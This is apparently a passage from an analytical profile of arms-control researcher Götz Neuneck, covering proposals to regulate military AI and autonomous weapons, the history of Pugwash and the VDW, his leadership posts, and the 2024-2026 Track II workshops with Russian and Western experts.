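Either rule would be hard for outsiders to check. Armies could keep sealed records of who approved each strike, but few would show them to anyone during a war. A smaller first step, based on Neuneck's approach to cyberspace, could be for governments to agree on terms, compare doctrines and announce exercises. This would not require software inspections, but it would not remove any weapons either.

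The other big objection is that rivals will not hold back. Jamming does not stop a drone that can finish its attack after losing its radio link, and neither Russia nor Ukraine is likely to give up that ability while they are fighting. In his slides, Neuneck suggests that American and Russian deployments could become part of an agreement if the political will exists. That is true, but the sceptics expect it to be missing.

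He has a better answer where restraint serves a state's own interests, as when he and Rothkirch argued earlier that the United States had the most to lose from weapons in space. *Deterring or Spiralling* (2025), a study by the Dutch security institute HCSS, offers some evidence that others see such interests too. It found that Western and Chinese writers both worry about technologies that destabilise deterrence, perhaps enough to support steps to reduce risk between Europe and China. That shared concern makes Neuneck's joint seminars look worthwhile.

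However, Europe and China cannot settle the matter by themselves. Fella and Bumeder point out that Russia is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that has not promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. They think a state that fears losing a conventional war benefits when its enemies worry about uncontrolled escalation, so the weaker side gives up more by making the promise. If so, Russia will probably want something in return, such as limits on Western missile defences or long-range conventional missiles, and AI cannot be negotiated separately.

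The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have made some progress. In 2020 some governments wanted a ban, while others thought existing law was enough or that it was too early to regulate. In 2023 governments told a UN expert group to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. In November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules, but again left that question open. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

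## What has Neuneck done in Pugwash and the German scientists' associations?

Neuneck chairs the governing bodies of Pugwash and the VDW, two organisations that nuclear physicists helped to found in the 1950s. Before he took these posts, he was the link between the two organisations for years.

### From the Manifesto to the VDW

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to the press in London. Its eleven signatories, most of them Nobel laureates, included Albert Einstein, who had signed it in the last days of his life. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs could wipe out humanity. They urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and asked scientists to meet and assess the danger.

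The Pugwash conferences are named after the Canadian fishing village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, the youngest signatory of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, became their main organiser. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international politics and eventually eliminate them.

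The German Pugwash group is as old as the conferences. Some signatories of the Göttingen Declaration of April 1957, including von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, formed it after the declaration, on the sidelines of a physics meeting. The VDW followed in 1959. Neuneck (2018) credits the signatories with arguing successfully against a nuclear-armed German army, but this is only partly right. West Germany never acquired nuclear weapons of its own, but in 1958 the Bundestag voted to give the army equipment that could deliver them, and German units later trained to use American warheads.

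The VDW still hosts the Pugwash group, and its Pugwash representative organises the group's meetings and publications. The physicist Klaus Gottstein held this post from 1975 to 1987. The group is small, with 17 people at its annual meeting in March 2024. Neuneck (2025), in *Bericht des Pugwash Beauftragten 2023-2025*, says the group is the same as the VDW's study group on European security, which meets online every month.

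### Two volumes of history

Neuneck has edited two books about this history. He and Schaaf based their 2007 volume on a symposium in Berlin in February 2006, because nobody had yet systematically documented the German group's history. The historian Dieter Hoffmann wrote about Einstein and his friend Max Born, who also signed the Manifesto. When the chemist Fritz Haber invited Born to work on poison gas and gas masks in 1915, Born refused because he thought that without some limit everything would soon be permitted. Otto Hahn, whom Born respected, joined Haber's gas unit.

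Hoffmann's chapter and another on British and American physicists cover the wider history. The accounts of the German group come mainly from participants such as Gottstein, whose report on the 1976 Pugwash conference in East Germany is also included. The book is therefore a good record of what the members did but a weaker guide to how much they achieved.

The second book came out of an event in Berlin on 9 July 2015, the Manifesto's sixtieth anniversary. Egon Bahr, Neuneck's first director in Hamburg, gave the main speech at the age of 93. It was his last public speech in Germany, and he died that August. The book appeared in German in 2016 and in English a year later as *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Bartosch, Neuneck and Wunderle, 2017).

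This volume also records a disagreement over banning nuclear weapons. Susanne Baumann of the German Foreign Office agreed that a ban was needed but did not expect one soon. Agnieszka Brugger, a member of the Bundestag, backed the campaign to ban the use of nuclear weapons under any circumstances and wanted NATO's tactical weapons withdrawn. The editors described the discussion with the audience as confrontational and thought the gap between supporters of a ban and supporters of gradual arms control had widened. Two years later 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which Germany has not joined.

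### Offices and dates

Neuneck was the VDW's Pugwash representative by July 2015, when he introduced Bahr at the anniversary event. The VDW (2026) still lists him in that post. His IFSH and Pugwash biographies do not give the year he started.

It is also unclear exactly when Neuneck became chair of the VDW, but it was between March 2021 and September 2025. The board, which chooses the chair, picked the climate researcher Hartmut Graßl in November 2015, according to the VDW's *Hartmut Graßl ist neuer Vorstandsvorsitzender der Vereinigung Deutscher Wissenschaftler e.V* (2015). The biochemist Ulrike Beisiegel joined him as co-chair in March 2021, according to the VDW's *Vereinigung Deutscher Wissenschaftler jetzt mit Doppelspitze* (2021). By September 2025 Neuneck was chair and Graßl headed the advisory board. IFSH lists Neuneck as chair of the VDW but only as a member of the Pugwash Council,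 so he may have become chair of the VDW before he became chair of the Council.

As chair he takes public positions on research policy. In the opening letter of the VDW's *Newsletter 3/2025*, he and the VDW office complained of growing pressure on German universities to do military research, which they called incompatible with open and free science. They also dismissed the debate about European or German nuclear weapons as superfluous. Their claim about research is too sweeping. Secrecy does conflict with open science, but some defence research is published, and Ukraine could hardly defend itself without the work of engineers.

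Neuneck became chair of the Pugwash Council probably between September and December 2024. Pugwash replaced most of its leadership that year. Hussain Al-Shahristani, an Iraqi nuclear scientist whom Saddam Hussein had imprisoned for refusing to work on a bomb, became president in the spring. In September the outgoing Council met in Vienna and elected the Argentine physicist Karen Hallberg as secretary general from January 2025, according to Pugwash's *Announcing Karen Hallberg as the next Secretary General* (2024). Hallberg had chaired the Council since August 2023, so that post became free. The meeting also elected a new Council, and Neuneck's *Jahresbericht 2024 des Pugwash-Beauftragten der VDW* (2025) reports that he was then elected its chair. The report gives no exact date but lists the election among the events of 2024. Pugwash still names him as chair.

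The Council is the main governing body of Pugwash. It sets the organisation's general direction, elects the secretary general and issues statements. Its members include Israelis and an Iranian, Indians and a Pakistani, Americans and Russians, and they sit as individuals, not as government representatives. As chair, Neuneck presumably leads its meetings. The secretary general runs the organisation from day to day, while the president is more of a public figurehead. Neuneck, the secretary general and the president all signed a statement on the anniversary of the atomic bombings that Pugwash (2025) issued in August. The fourth signatory was Tatsujiro Suzuki, who chairs the executive committee. Neuneck may have sat on that committee too, but the IFSH does not list it among his posts.

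He also leads the German Physical Society (DPG) working group on physics and disarmament. *Neuneck*, his biography on the Pugwash website, gives 2001 as the starting date, though 2003 is also cited. In October 2025 the DPG held a two-day workshop on the opportunities and risks of quantum technologies, with 80 participants.

Neuneck represents the Union of German Academies at the Amaldi conferences, where national academies of science discuss arms control. He attended one in Rome. In 2015 he was again in the German delegation to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the IFSH, he is also an elected foreign member of the Russian and Armenian academies of science.

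### Talking to Russians in 2024

Neuneck and Pugwash's programme director, Poul Christiansen, organised a series of Track II workshops in 2024 with other Council members. Pugwash holds such meetings under the Chatham House rule, which allows participants to report what people said but not who said it. A Russian researcher can therefore discuss a concession that Moscow officially rejects without being publicly linked to it.

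Seventeen experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe met in Istanbul on 12 and 13 April to discuss what could follow New START, and three more spoke by video. According to Pugwash's *Istanbul workshop on Strategic Arms Control* (2024), the participants expected the outcome of the war in Ukraine to determine whether Washington and Moscow would negotiate, and about what. But they did not think peace would be enough for an agreement, because all the nuclear powers were modernising their weapons and no strong political group in Washington, Moscow or Beijing was pushing for one.

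A second Istanbul workshop in May brought together 22 people from Europe, the United States, Russia and Turkey to discuss nuclear and conventional arms control and confidence-building measures. Pugwash's *Istanbul workshop on European Security* (2024) dates it to 24 and 25 May and mentions a forthcoming summary report, but contains no results. Neuneck gives the same dates in one part of his report and 22 and 23 May in another, probably by mistake.

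In October, 20 participants met in Belgrade to discuss deterrence and Europe's future security order. They thought Russia and Ukraine had no common interest in negotiating and did not know who could monitor or guarantee a ceasefire, so they expected a long war that might end in an armistice. Pugwash's *Belgrade workshop on European Security* (2024) also says that any later treaty will be harder to negotiate because nuclear and conventional forces increasingly overlap, for example when one type of missile can carry either kind of warhead. Governments can therefore no longer easily negotiate about one without the other. The participants agreed that experts should work harder on arms control.

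### Hiroshima and after

Pugwash held its 63rd conference, its first in eight years, in Hiroshima from 1 to 5 November 2025. Hiroshima Prefecture counted about 150 participants, with invited guests from 38 countries. The German Foundation for Peace Research granted €7,500 for a project that Neuneck led in connection with the conference. The foundation's *63. Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* dates the event to 13 and 14 November, probably a copying error, since those are the dates of the VDW's AI conference in Berlin.

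Neuneck chaired a public panel on reducing nuclear arsenals with a former Russian ambassador, an American political scientist and a Chinese nuclear expert. The harder conversations took place in closed sessions. The programme from Pugwash (2025) lists Pavlo Klimkin, a former Ukrainian foreign minister, in the same session on European security as Sergey Oznobishchev of IMEMO, the former Russian partner in the Deep Cuts project. Few other organisations could have put them on the same panel in the fourth year of the war in Ukraine.

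On the last day the Council adopted Pugwash's *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025), which called on states to promise never to use nuclear weapons first or against countries that have none. The Council also rejected nuclear deterrence, saying it offers no real security. Most NATO governments would strongly disagree, and since 2022 they have been able to point out that Russia has attacked Ukraine but no member of the alliance. Defenders of the Council's view can reply that deterrence has to work every time, and that Russia's own nuclear weapons made NATO more cautious about helping Ukraine.

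A month later Pugwash (2025) published a longer Council statement with more practical proposals. The Council wanted governments to pause new missile defences and to agree on what AI does in nuclear systems before trying to regulate it. It also proposed that arms control address particular weapons and doctrines, not just the number of warheads and launchers. Neuneck's proposed ban on new nuclear-armed delivery systems would fit the part about weapons. The part about doctrines is weaker because inspectors cannot check how a president intends to use the launchers they count. As chair, Neuneck shares responsibility for both texts, but they don't show how much of either he wrote.

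In 2026 Pugwash returned to the effects of a nuclear war, the subject of the VDW's 1970 study. It held a workshop in Stockholm in June with its Finnish group and a disarmament project at SOAS, University of London. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects the resulting papers and focuses on the Nordic countries. A United Nations scientific panel is studying the effects worldwide, and Pugwash wants the findings to reach policymakers.

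### Do such talks change anything?

In their preface, Bartosch and colleagues claim that Pugwash laid the foundation for arms-control treaties and helped to end the Cold War. Bahr made the smaller claim that Pugwash had created trust and restrained harmful developments. He had negotiated with Moscow himself, so his judgement carries some weight.

The best historical case for Pugwash's influence is missile defence. In the 1960s American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and related meetings that a missile shield would make the other side build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was unconvinced in 1967 and told President Johnson that defence was moral and attack immoral. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their missile defences. Cost and doubts about the technology also mattered, but the scientists had helped explain why a limit could serve both sides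 before their leaders were ready to negotiate.

Since 2022 political leaders have not been ready for arms-control talks. Russia and China refused to hold them with the United States in 2024, according to British Pugwash's *Annual Report of the Executive Committee 2024* (2025). In 2025 Moscow offered to keep observing New START's limits on deployed weapons for a year after the treaty expired, but Washington did not take up the offer, according to British Pugwash's *Annual Report of the Executive Committee 2025* (2026). Unofficial talks cannot make up for this lack of interest. Their influence is also very hard to trace, because under the Chatham House rule outsiders cannot tell whose idea later reached a ministry. Russian experts who work for state institutes may have little freedom to depart from the official line, even in private.

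Some Europeans object to the talks themselves. At a workshop in Warsaw organised by the think tank BASIC, some participants saw no place for Russia in a future European security order because it does not share the rest of Europe's norms. Others thought Russia would have a place, particularly in arms control. History supports the second view. The United States and the Soviet Union shared a fear of nuclear war but few norms when they agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, in the middle of the Vietnam War.

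The same dispute came up in July 2026, when Pugwash gathered 12 experts in Yerevan to plan a multi-year project on Europe after the war. In *Yerevan workshop on the future of European security*, Christiansen and Christoph (2026) concede that a non-governmental group can do very little to end the fighting. Some participants stressed that talking to a government that had changed borders by force would do serious political damage. Others replied that without talks, each side's most dangerous assumptions about the other would go untested.

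The group saw more promise in small military steps that do not depend on a peace settlement, such as direct lines between commanders and advance notice of missile launches. In a study the participants discussed, all ten agreements of this kind were still in force, while agreements that limited forces had survived less often. That is encouraging, but these agreements last partly because they require so little. A government gains almost nothing by leaving an agreement to announce its missile tests, and it can build more missiles without leaving.

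Participants also suggested revisiting Pugwash's old proposals for non-offensive defence, Neuneck's subject in Starnberg. The war in Ukraine has provided new evidence for both sides of that debate. In 2022 small teams with anti-tank weapons helped to stop the Russian columns outside Kyiv, much as Afheldt had imagined. But Ukraine soon also wanted long-range missiles to hit the airfields and depots behind the front, which supports Mahncke's objection.
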